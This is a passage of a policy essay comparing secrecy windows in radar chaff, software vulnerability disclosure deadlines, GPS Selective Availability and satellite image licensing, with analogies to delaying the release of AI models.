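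German engineers were almost as quick. On 10 August, seventeen days after the first raid, they demonstrated an addition to the Würzburg that used the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when the object reflecting it is moving. A bomber flies much faster than a strip of paper drifts, so the radar could tell them apart. They showed an improved version in September.

Bomber Command's loss rate from the first Hamburg raid to mid-November was 4.1%. An airman had to survive thirty operations to complete a tour. His chance of doing so was about 24% at a loss rate of 4.7% and about 28% at 4.1%. It would have been 43% at 2.8%, the average for the four Hamburg raids. A later newspaper article in the Papers Past archive says that losses fell to nearly half for some months, but the official figures show a fall that large only for about ten days. Chaff may still have reduced losses more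 than the official figures suggest, since losses had been rising and the later raids went deeper into Germany.

Britain had used the wait to work on protecting its own radar. The feared retaliation had little effect, either because that work succeeded or because Germany had too few bombers left to make good use of the strips.

Josef Kammhuber, who led the German night fighters, thought the British had chosen the right moment to start using chaff. According to Weapons and Warfare, he said after the war that German industry could have built large numbers of chaff-proof radar sets if the British had started earlier. By July 1943 the V-2 rocket and other programmes were taking up its capacity. Kammhuber had a motive to blame the factories for his fighters' failure, but his argument is plausible.

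The size of the British force is another reason for waiting. A surprise that fades within days is more useful to a larger force, and in March 1942 Harris had an average of only 421 bombers available for operations. That reason no longer applied by 23 May 1943, when he sent 826 to Dortmund without chaff.

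## Software flaws kept secret until a fix was ready

A software fix reveals the flaw it repairs, just as the first use of radar chaff revealed the device. Coordinated disclosure therefore keeps a flaw secret only until the fix is ready, and early access to an AI model follows the same pattern. Landolt and colleagues write that this kind of secrecy is useful only if attackers don't already know the flaw, the maker finishes the fix before somebody else finds the flaw, and working backwards from the fix to an attack takes longer than installing it.

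### Where the 90-day deadline came from

For more than a decade, Google's security researchers let software makers decide when to publish the flaws the researchers had found. Many fixes took over six months and some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019), the team Google set up to find flaws in widely used software. Project Zero instead gave makers 90 days, after which it published the details whether or not a fix existed. By July 2025, makers had fixed 95.5% of about 2,100 flaws before the details were published. One company responded 40% faster, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

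The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to software makers, generally gave them 120 days to release a fix. In 2022 it cut this to as little as 30 days for critical flaws that an earlier fix had failed to close, according to TechTarget's *Zero Day Initiative launches new bug disclosure timelines* (2022). OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) set no deadline by default, because the company expected its models to find more complex bugs that would take longer to fix.

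In *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008), Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu explain why a deadline helps. In their model, a public body decides how long a flaw stays secret, and the software maker decides when to finish the fix. The maker bears only part of the damage to its customers, so it tends to take longer than is best for society.

Suppose a company can write a fix in 60 days for $60,000, and halving the time doubles the cost. Attacks do $1,000 of damage a day while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers may have found it, and $10,000 a day once it is public but unfixed. The company bears a quarter of the damage.

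| Deadline for publication | Fix arrives | Cost of the fix | Damage from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | Day 38 | $95,000 | $379,000 | $474,000 |
| 60 days | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| None | Day 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |

Publishing a flaw at once makes the company hurry, but attackers still have 38 days to exploit it before a fix is ready. Without a deadline the company takes 120 days, because most of the damage falls on other people. With a 60-day deadline it finishes on the last day, before the daily damage grows tenfold. The best deadline therefore falls between immediate publication and unlimited secrecy. Arora and colleagues also found that extra time does not always produce a better fix.

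### Kaminsky's flaw, 2008

The internet's naming system turns a web address into the number of the computer that holds the site. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to make it accept forged answers, which could have sent a bank's customers to a thief's copy of its site. The flaw affected products from many companies, so a company that released its fix early would have exposed the others. Engineers met at Microsoft on 31 March and agreed to release their fixes together, which they did 99 days later, on 8 July.

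They also chose a fix that did not point to the kind of forgery Kaminsky had found. It made every request harder to predict, which blocked many kinds of forgery at once. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate about the flaw in public until he explained it at a conference in early August.

Dozens of people at competing companies had kept the flaw secret for more than three months, but it stayed secret for only 13 days once researchers everywhere could study the fix. On 21 July a German researcher published a good guess at the flaw, and a security firm that Kaminsky had briefed accidentally posted a confirmation. Attack code was public within days. By Kaminsky's count, 86% of people who tested their servers just after the release were vulnerable, compared with 52% on 24 July, so the 13 days protected about a third of them.

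### Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–2018

Project Zero told the chipmakers Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017 about flaws in their processors that could let one program read another's data. On a shared cloud server, one customer might be able to read another's passwords. Project Zero extended its disclosure deadline, and the flaws stayed secret for 216 days, the longest of the ten cases in which it has listed an extension.

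The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018. But programmers develop Linux in the open, and outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change that made machines slower. Press reports forced the companies to publish on 3 January. Project Zero now considers a public source code change that fixes a flaw to be usually the same as publishing the flaw, even if nobody labels it a security fix.

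Intel had told some large customers about the flaws early. The Wall Street Journal reported that they included the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, and that the US Department of Homeland Security learned of the flaws from the news. Intel told Congress that it had not warned the government because it saw no sign of anyone exploiting them. There is no public evidence that Beijing used the flaws either, but Chinese officials could have learned of them from those companies months before American officials did. Intel chose the customers it needed to test and install the fixes, and nobody involved was responsible for considering government networks.

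Smaller cloud companies were also left out, and one complained that its rivals had a six-month head start. Even with seven months to prepare, Intel released an update that made some machines restart unexpectedly, and on 22 January it advised customers to stop installing it.

### EternalBlue, 2017

The NSA had used the Windows flaw behind its EternalBlue hacking tool for at least five years when it learned that someone had stolen its tools. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had been publishing and advertising them since August 2016. The agency warned Microsoft about the flaw, and Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April, and on 12 May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

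Organisations had 59 days to install the fix before the WannaCry attack. In England, the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital trusts, although the health service's technology agency had told them in March and April to patch their systems.

The NSA was right for years that nobody else was using the flaw, but it could not keep EternalBlue, its own tool for exploiting it, safe. If it had told Microsoft about the flaw in 2012, far fewer machines would have been unpatched in 2017. The agency would also have lost whatever intelligence EternalBlue produced, and outsiders cannot judge how valuable that was.

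### What states do with a first look

The White House published the rules of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to its maker submits it to a board of about ten departments and agencies, including Homeland Security, Commerce, Defense and the CIA. The NSA runs the board's secretariat. The board is supposed to favour telling the maker, but it can keep a flaw secret for intelligence or law enforcement and must reconsider that decision every year. Flaws that an agency obtained under a secrecy agreement with a seller or a foreign partner can be exempt from the process.

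The NSA said in 2015 that it had told software makers about 91% of the flaws that went through its own review, but it did not say whether it had used any of them first. The government's first public count, for the 2023 fiscal year, listed 39 disclosed flaws, including ten it had kept in earlier years, but not the number it still held. Percentages are also a poor guide, because an agency could disclose 91 minor flaws and keep nine as powerful as EternalBlue. The process does sometimes serve defence, as in January 2020, when the NSA reported a serious Windows flaw to Microsoft and took public credit for doing so.

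Since September 2021, China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. Researchers may not share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Even a quick fix usually takes a couple of weeks, so the ministry learns of flaws before they can be repaired. Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council in 2023, traced how these reports reach a body run by the Ministry of State Security, which hacks foreign targets.

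Chinese officials have enforced the rule. In late 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported a flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging tool, to its maintainers. The flaw was one of the worst in years, and the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the government as well.

Microsoft suggested in 2022, based on timing, that China's rule on reporting flaws probably explained why Chinese state hackers were using more unknown flaws. In an older and more specific case, a Chinese researcher won a prize in November 2018 for an attack on the iPhone. MIT Technology Review later reported that the attack was used to spy on Uyghurs before Apple fixed the flaw in January 2019. The evidence that early government access to flaws leads to attacks is therefore stronger for China than for the United States, but EternalBlue did more known damage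 than any flaw traced to the Chinese system.

A government that keeps a flaw secret is betting that nobody else will find it. A 2017 study by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimated that other people rediscover 15% to 20% of flaws within a year, compared with an older estimate of 5.7%. If several laboratories now have models that can find the same flaw, the bet is worse for either government than it was when the NSA kept EternalBlue.

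### PHP, October 2026

About 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. In 2024 a developer working for the project noticed signs of a memory problem. Nobody knew how to exploit it, and the maintainers could not agree on a fix that would keep older software working, so the work stalled. The project later called this an organisational failure, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). It has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026).

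On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that the fault could let a stranger take over a server, and OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day. Researchers at the security firm Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said that the flaws were decades old and that proving they were exploitable took a chain of steps people could barely manage, until frontier models made it easier. The maintainers also used such models to check reports and group those with the same cause, though ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reports that a person made every decision and worked on every patch.

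The project gave Linux distributors the fixes in advance and planned a joint release for 22 October. Most of the account below comes from Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, which draws on the PHP Foundation's account.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' official numbers circulate online, without technical details |
| 20 October, 19:30 | PHP moves the release forward by a day |
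| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif accidentally publishes a video of its attack working, then deletes it |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly first sees a scanning tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The security firm Chainguard publishes software containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | PHP releases the fix to everyone |

The consultant who posted the numbers said his contact had told him there was no embargo. Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic* reports that Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release, saying he had consulted other researchers and made the fix available to everyone, not only customers. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could study the fix while other users were still waiting for it. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* points out that the system has no legal force and works only because its members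 want it to. Companies that publish first gain attention by putting other companies' customers at risk.

The flaws may have become known before the release. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, Amazon recorded an attempt to use them against one of its decoy servers on 17 October and does not know how the attacker learned of them. After the release, Cloudflare saw hundreds of thousands of attempts within two hours and then millions. London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services took websites offline, and Australia's cyber security agency took down the site that carried its advice on the flaws.

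Soon after the release, Amazon warned that attackers were exploiting the flaws on a large scale, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but nobody had yet confirmed a successful attack on a real organisation. In mid-November, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* described millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through Palo Alto firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet. Attacking a live system was harder than demonstrating the flaws. But the security firm Check Point later traced attacks on its own gateways back to 30 October, and Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the attackers installed back doors and tools for destroying virtual servers. Victims often discover a break-in months afterwards, so the count will probably grow.

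### How AI shortens the secret

Other evidence suggests that when two parties find the same flaw on the same day, it may be more than a coincidence. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bug reward programme now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Total reports have presumably risen too, so the chance that any one flaw has a second finder has grown less than fifteenfold. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security analyst Himanshu Anand says he reported a flaw in an online shop in April and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Another researcher agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributors that spring, but outsiders who had found the same kind of flaw broke the embargo within hours, before any distributor had a fix.

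The time from fix to attack has also fallen. With a language model's help, Anand turned a published fix for React, a popular tool for building websites, into a working attack in 30 minutes. He says this used to take experts days, though his example covers only one experienced person and one fix. Commercial software should be harder to attack this way because its makers ship only compiled programs. *CyberBinGym* (2026) notes that working backwards from compiled programs has traditionally taken days or weeks, and offers tasks to measure whether AI agents can do it.

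A widely quoted industry average doesn't isolate how quickly attackers study fixes. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time from fix to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 in 2025. The average is negative because attackers often strike before a fix exists. If they use one flaw 30 days before its fix and another 16 days after, the average is minus 7. It therefore falls when attackers find more unknown flaws, even if nobody studies fixes any faster. PHP is a better test of speed in 2026, though it is only a single case. Attempts came within hours of the release, and documented break-ins followed nine days later.

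Even before AI was good at this work, software makers had begun to announce flaws sooner after fixing them. *X.js* (2026) examined flaws in packages for Node.js, a system for running web software, and found that the median gap between a fix and the public notice fell from 162 days for notices up to 2018 to between one and five days since 2023.

Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* concludes that releasing an update, which reveals the flaw it fixes, can be the best policy only if attackers can easily find unknown flaws. They will then attack anyway, so the update protects users more than it helps attackers. AI makes flaws easier to find.

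### Thirty days instead of ninety

In November 2026 Project Zero dropped its rule giving users an extra 30 days to install a fix before it published the details. It now publishes 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the flaw has been fixed. Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that the deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. The team now assumes, as an imperfect approximation, that attackers need no time to work out an attack from a fix.

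From January 2027, Anthropic will shorten its disclosure deadline to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026). It will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure software. Project Zero refuses to vary its deadline by severity, arguing that attackers are no less likely to find a minor flaw. That is probably true, but a maintainer with twenty reports still needs to know which to fix first.

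Shorter deadlines help only if makers can meet them. For the company with the $60,000 fix, suppose rediscovery becomes so common that attacks on the secret flaw cost $4,000 a day instead of $1,000. The best deadline falls from 60 days to about 38, and the total cost is $247,000. A 30-day deadline costs $294,000, hardly better than the $300,000 for 60 days, because the company still takes 38 days to release the fix and attackers have the details for the last eight. If AI halved the cost of writing fixes, the company would meet the 30-day deadline and the total would drop to $180,000.

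Anthropic argues that models now help to write fixes. PHP's maintainers had such help and still took 71 days, which is a reason not to rely on it. Under a strict 30-day rule, the details would have been public for almost six weeks before the fix. Software makers consulted by Project Zero also feared that some companies would stop trying, or would fix Project Zero's findings before more serious flaws reported by people who set no deadline. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted WannaCry, predicted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up".

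Organisations take a median of 43 days to install a fix, according to Verizon, and disclosure deadlines do not change that. If attackers can work out the flaw from the fix within hours, the main danger falls in those weeks, and keeping the flaw secret for longer beforehand does not shorten them. Some defences work before the fix is installed. On the day of the PHP release, Cloudflare had filters against the known attacks in place for all its customers, including those on free plans. These filters do not protect sites that connect to the internet directly, and at the time 73% of PHP installations online ran versions that the project no longer supported.

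## GPS accuracy and satellite images

Under Project Zero's deadlines, everyone knows in advance when a secret will end. American officials eventually adopted similar time limits for satellite images, after decades of restricting how much detail companies could sell. During the 1990s they also deliberately made GPS, the satellite navigation system, less accurate for civilians. Both restrictions lost most of their value before officials lifted them.

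### A deliberate error

A GPS receiver calculates its position by timing signals from at least four satellites. The system's designers expected the civilian signal to be accurate to about 100 metres and the encrypted military signal to about 10. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) reports that the difference in tests was much smaller. In the late 1970s the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended limiting civilian accuracy to between 300 and 500 metres. The Pentagon chose 500, then changed the limit to 100 in 1983.

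The military created the error, called Selective Availability, by varying the satellites' clocks, and it could also send out false data about their orbits. The signal travels 30 metres in 100 billionths of a second, so a tiny clock error was enough. Military receivers had keys that removed the error. The degradation began on 25 March 1990, according to *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, a government handout from 2000. The military set it to zero that September for the war against Iraq, because it had too few receivers that could use the military signal and the restriction would have handicapped its own troops. It restored the degradation on 1 July 1991.

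President Clinton ended the degradation just after midnight on 2 May 2000, Washington time. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* compares measurements from a station in Erlanger, Kentucky, before and after the change. On 1 May, 95% of calculated positions fell within a radius of 45 metres, and on 3 May within 6.3 metres. The station's receiver was better than most people's, and the error had often been smaller than the official limit. *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* predicted that accuracy for ordinary users would improve from 100 metres to 20.

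### How users removed the error

Civilians could undo the degradation without the military's keys. Suppose a satellite's clock is wrong by 100 billionths of a second, so every receiver overestimates its distance from that satellite by 30 metres. A harbour authority with a receiver at a precisely surveyed position on a pier can calculate the true distance, detect the extra 30 metres and broadcast a correction by radio. A nearby ship then subtracts 30 metres from its own measurement. The harbour authority repeats this for every satellite in view, often enough to keep up with the changing error.

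This technique, differential GPS, gave positions accurate to between one and seven metres, better than the basic signal would have been even without the deliberate error. GAO's *Global Positioning Technology* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, found nine federal agencies designing or running such systems, including the Coast Guard, the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps is part of the department that was degrading the signal. The government had committed more than $518 million to the technology through 1998. One part of the government was therefore paying to remove an error that another part had added, though not all the money went on this, because differential GPS also corrects natural errors and can warn pilots when a satellite fails.

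The Pentagon argued that enemies were more likely to use the uncorrected GPS signal, because differential GPS took more skill, and that the US military could jam or destroy the correction stations. The National Research Council disagreed. A small station took less than an hour to install and could broadcast in short, faint bursts that were hard to detect. Commercial correction services already covered most populated areas, and Russia's GLONASS satellites offered another accurate signal. An enemy able to build guided weapons could presumably use one of these alternatives. An error of 100 metres also would not protect a city from an attacker who only wanted to cause terror.

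### Denying GPS in one region

The Council's committee recommended setting the error to zero immediately and relying on jamming, in which the military drowns out the civilian signal around a battlefield. Jamming also defeats differential GPS, because a correction is useless to a receiver that can't pick up the satellites' signals. It doesn't affect users elsewhere, whereas the deliberate error was the same for an enemy gunner and a farmer in Kansas. *Frequently Asked Questions About Selective Availability* (2001) confirms that the military could not apply the error to one region.

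However, American military receivers also had trouble finding their own encrypted signal when someone jammed the civilian one. The committee thought the forces could learn to operate under jamming in less than three years. Congress pushed in the same direction with a clause, reproduced in UNOLS's *Defense Authorization Conference Report*, that barred the Pentagon from degrading the civilian signal after 1 May 1996 unless it submitted a plan for denying GPS to enemies and resisting jamming.

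The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) then promised to end the degradation within a decade, leaving the forces time to prepare, with the president reviewing it every year from 2000. At the first review, the defence secretary, William Cohen, concluded that the degradation had "minimal military utility" and that the military could block signals in a region if it had to. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) said that the military had demonstrated this ability. The restriction ended six years before the deadline, once the military had a substitute. Commey's proposal to tie an AI model's release to milestones follows the same logic.

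In a memo released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026), Clinton's advisers wrote that they also hoped to discourage Europe from building its own system, Galileo. A 1995 study described by Lopez had already warned that the degradation made foreign governments doubt America's commitment to GPS. The European Union nevertheless approved Galileo in 2002 and began offering services in 2016, and China completed worldwide coverage with its BeiDou system in 2020.

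The doubts had some basis, because Clinton's order also told the Pentagon to keep its ability to switch the error back on. The government gave up that option only in September 2007, when it decided to buy future satellites without the feature, according to *Selective Availability*. The error would now achieve little even if the satellites could produce it, because an ordinary phone can also use Russian, European and Chinese signals.

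### Limits on satellite images

Commercial satellites are privately owned, so the US government controls them through licences. Congress gave the Commerce Department the power to license them in 1992. In March 1994 Clinton allowed American companies to sell images with a resolution of one metre, in which each pixel covers a square of ground one metre wide. Russia was already selling two-metre images from its spy satellites. The policy also let the government order companies to stop taking or selling images in a crisis, a power known as shutter control.

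The resolution limit later moved to half a metre. In 2008 the American company GeoEye launched a satellite that could take images at a resolution of 0.41 metres, but it had to blur them to half a metre for most customers, much like the degraded GPS signal. In June 2014 the government let another company, DigitalGlobe, sell images at 0.4 metres immediately and at 0.25 metres six months after its next satellite entered service. DigitalGlobe had argued that the old limit helped its foreign competitors.

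Images of Israel had a stricter limit. Under a 1996 law, the Kyl–Bingaman Amendment, American companies may not sell images of Israel that are more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. The limit is supposed to follow the market, but officials have to notice when the market changes. It was still two metres in May 2020, although European companies had been selling half-metre satellite images for years. That July the US government changed it to 0.4 metres, so a parked car that had covered about two pixels in an image could now cover about fifty.

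### The 2020 licensing rule

In *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the part of the Commerce Department that issues the licences, explained why it had stopped trusting permanent limits. There were about 29 foreign systems in 2006, and more than 250 others had since begun operating or were planned. American companies could sell radar images, which can be taken at night and through cloud, no finer than 0.5 metres, while foreign firms sold them at 0.24 metres. If NOAA loosened the American limit whenever a foreign company passed it, American firms could only catch up with their foreign competitors. NOAA also thought strict rules had arguably led some companies to set up abroad, as they had with encryption.

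NOAA originally proposed sorting satellites by the danger they posed. After companies objected, it sorted them instead by whether customers could already buy comparable images. The Space Review called the result a surprising turn in the industry's favour.

- **Tier 1:** comparable images are available from sources that the United States doesn't license, such as foreign companies. The operator gets only the basic conditions, without shutter control.
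- **Tier 2:** comparable images are available, but only from American licence holders. The government can order all of them to stop temporarily.
- **Tier 3:** nobody sells comparable images. The government can also add temporary conditions for that satellite.

Under eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the rule's current text, two sets of images are comparable if a customer could substitute one for the other, considering resolution and other factors such as how often the satellite returns. Images count as available only if somebody other than a government can readily and consistently get them. A Chinese military satellite with a sharper camera does not put an American company in Tier 1, because ordinary buyers cannot get its images.

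For Tier 3, the defence or foreign secretary has 21 days to propose conditions. These last one year from the time the government gets images good enough to judge the satellite. Commerce can extend them twice, by a year each time. After three years they end, unless the secretary who wants them personally asks for a further extension. Much like sovereign hardening, the conditions are meant to give the government time to change its own operations, for example by moving sensitive work indoors, before foreign companies can sell the same pictures.

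Suppose an American company plans an infrared satellite with a resolution of three metres, when the best such images on sale are at ten.

| Date | What happens | Tier | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | The company applies for a licence | 3 | Require it to blur images to ten metres |
| January 2028 | The satellite delivers its first good images | 3 | Keep the blurring for a year |
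| January 2029 | Commerce grants an extension | 3 | Keep the blurring for another year |
| January 2030 | The condition expires and sales of sharp images begin | 2 | Order a temporary stop in a crisis |
| June 2030 | An Indian company sells equivalent images | 1 | Enforce only the basic conditions |
| 2031 | The Indian company goes bankrupt | 1 | Enforce only the basic conditions |

If the Indian company had started selling in June 2028, the blurring would have ended as soon as Commerce moved the American satellite to Tier 1. The last row follows from a provision that a satellite can't move back up just because a foreign competitor disappears. It could move up only if its owner asked to change the licence, for instance to add a sharper camera.

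A temporary condition is allowed only if the danger is specific, the condition works against it, and no milder measure is enough. But Commerce must accept the defence or foreign secretary's findings on these points as final, so the time limit probably protects companies more than these tests do.

The limit has worked so far. On 19 July 2023, three years after the rule took effect, NOAA removed 39 temporary conditions, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*. These included all the temporary conditions on one common type of radar satellite. The defence secretary kept a small number and must justify them again each year.

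### Paying companies, or asking them

In October 2001, when American forces attacked Afghanistan, the Ikonos satellite was the main commercial source of one-metre images. The Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to the satellite's pictures of the country for about two months, at roughly $1.9 million a month, instead of using shutter control. This avoided a likely legal challenge from news organisations, and the satellite's owner lost nothing. The agency could afford the deal because there was essentially only one seller.

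A similar payment could persuade AI developers to wait. In the two-developer table, paying each developer a little over $40 million would make waiting its better choice, whatever the other did. But the payment would not stop a foreign developer, and a company might exaggerate how much the delay was costing it.

The government has also had satellite images withheld by asking. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, the American company Planet Labs began delaying its images of the Middle East by 14 days. On 5 April it told customers that it would withhold them indefinitely at the government's request, according to Space.com's *'It probably will start a precedent'*. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that works on space policy, thought this would affect the American public's understanding of the war more than it would affect the fighting. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital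 Silence* (2026) announced the images' return in July.

In *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn't Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), the researcher Ollie Ballinger says that American companies comply with government requests because the government is their biggest customer. This kind of pressure has no tiers or time limit. OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6 also began with a request.

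### What made the restrictions last

| | GPS accuracy | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the source | The US military | Private companies with US licences |
| Other suppliers | Russia, with an incomplete system | Few in 1994, dozens by 2020 |
| How customers got round it | Differential correction | Foreign sellers |
| Why officials relented | The military could jam a region instead | Limits mostly hurt American companies |

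Owning the GPS satellites gave the government the tightest control, and it changed the signal worldwide within a minute or two. But users could still correct the error. Licensing worked for satellite images while there were few suppliers, but the limits lost their effect as foreign companies entered the market. The foreign-availability test ends restrictions that no longer keep anything from buyers, which makes the remaining ones easier to defend.

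Commerce applied no such test when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5. Under the satellite rule, Anthropic's evidence that other companies' models could produce the same results would have been an argument for Tier 1. NOAA also can't add conditions to a satellite licence after issuing it unless the owner asks for a change.

But the test would be harder to apply to AI. A foreign company advertises its satellite's resolution, and anyone can buy a picture to check, but no single number describes an AI model's abilities in the same way. Britain's AI Security Institute found that the same Chinese model lagged by different amounts on different hacking tests. The three-year limit would also be far too long. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind, so a foreign equivalent would probably end most restrictions within a year.

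Open-weight models also can't be blocked in a single region the way GPS can. Jamming works because a GPS receiver needs a live signal, but a downloaded model runs without one. A developer can still cut off customers of a hosted model, but the June recall showed how hard it is to separate them by country.

The largest difference between these technologies and AI is how delay affects defenders. The Pentagon could learn to jam GPS before civilians had accurate signals, and an army can hide its equipment without buying commercial pictures of it. Keeping the best GPS and satellite images from most customers therefore left the state's own preparations for their release largely unaffected. But a hospital's software supplier may need the withheld AI model itself to find the flaws that attackers will look for, so withholding it can slow the repairs that the delay is meant to allow.
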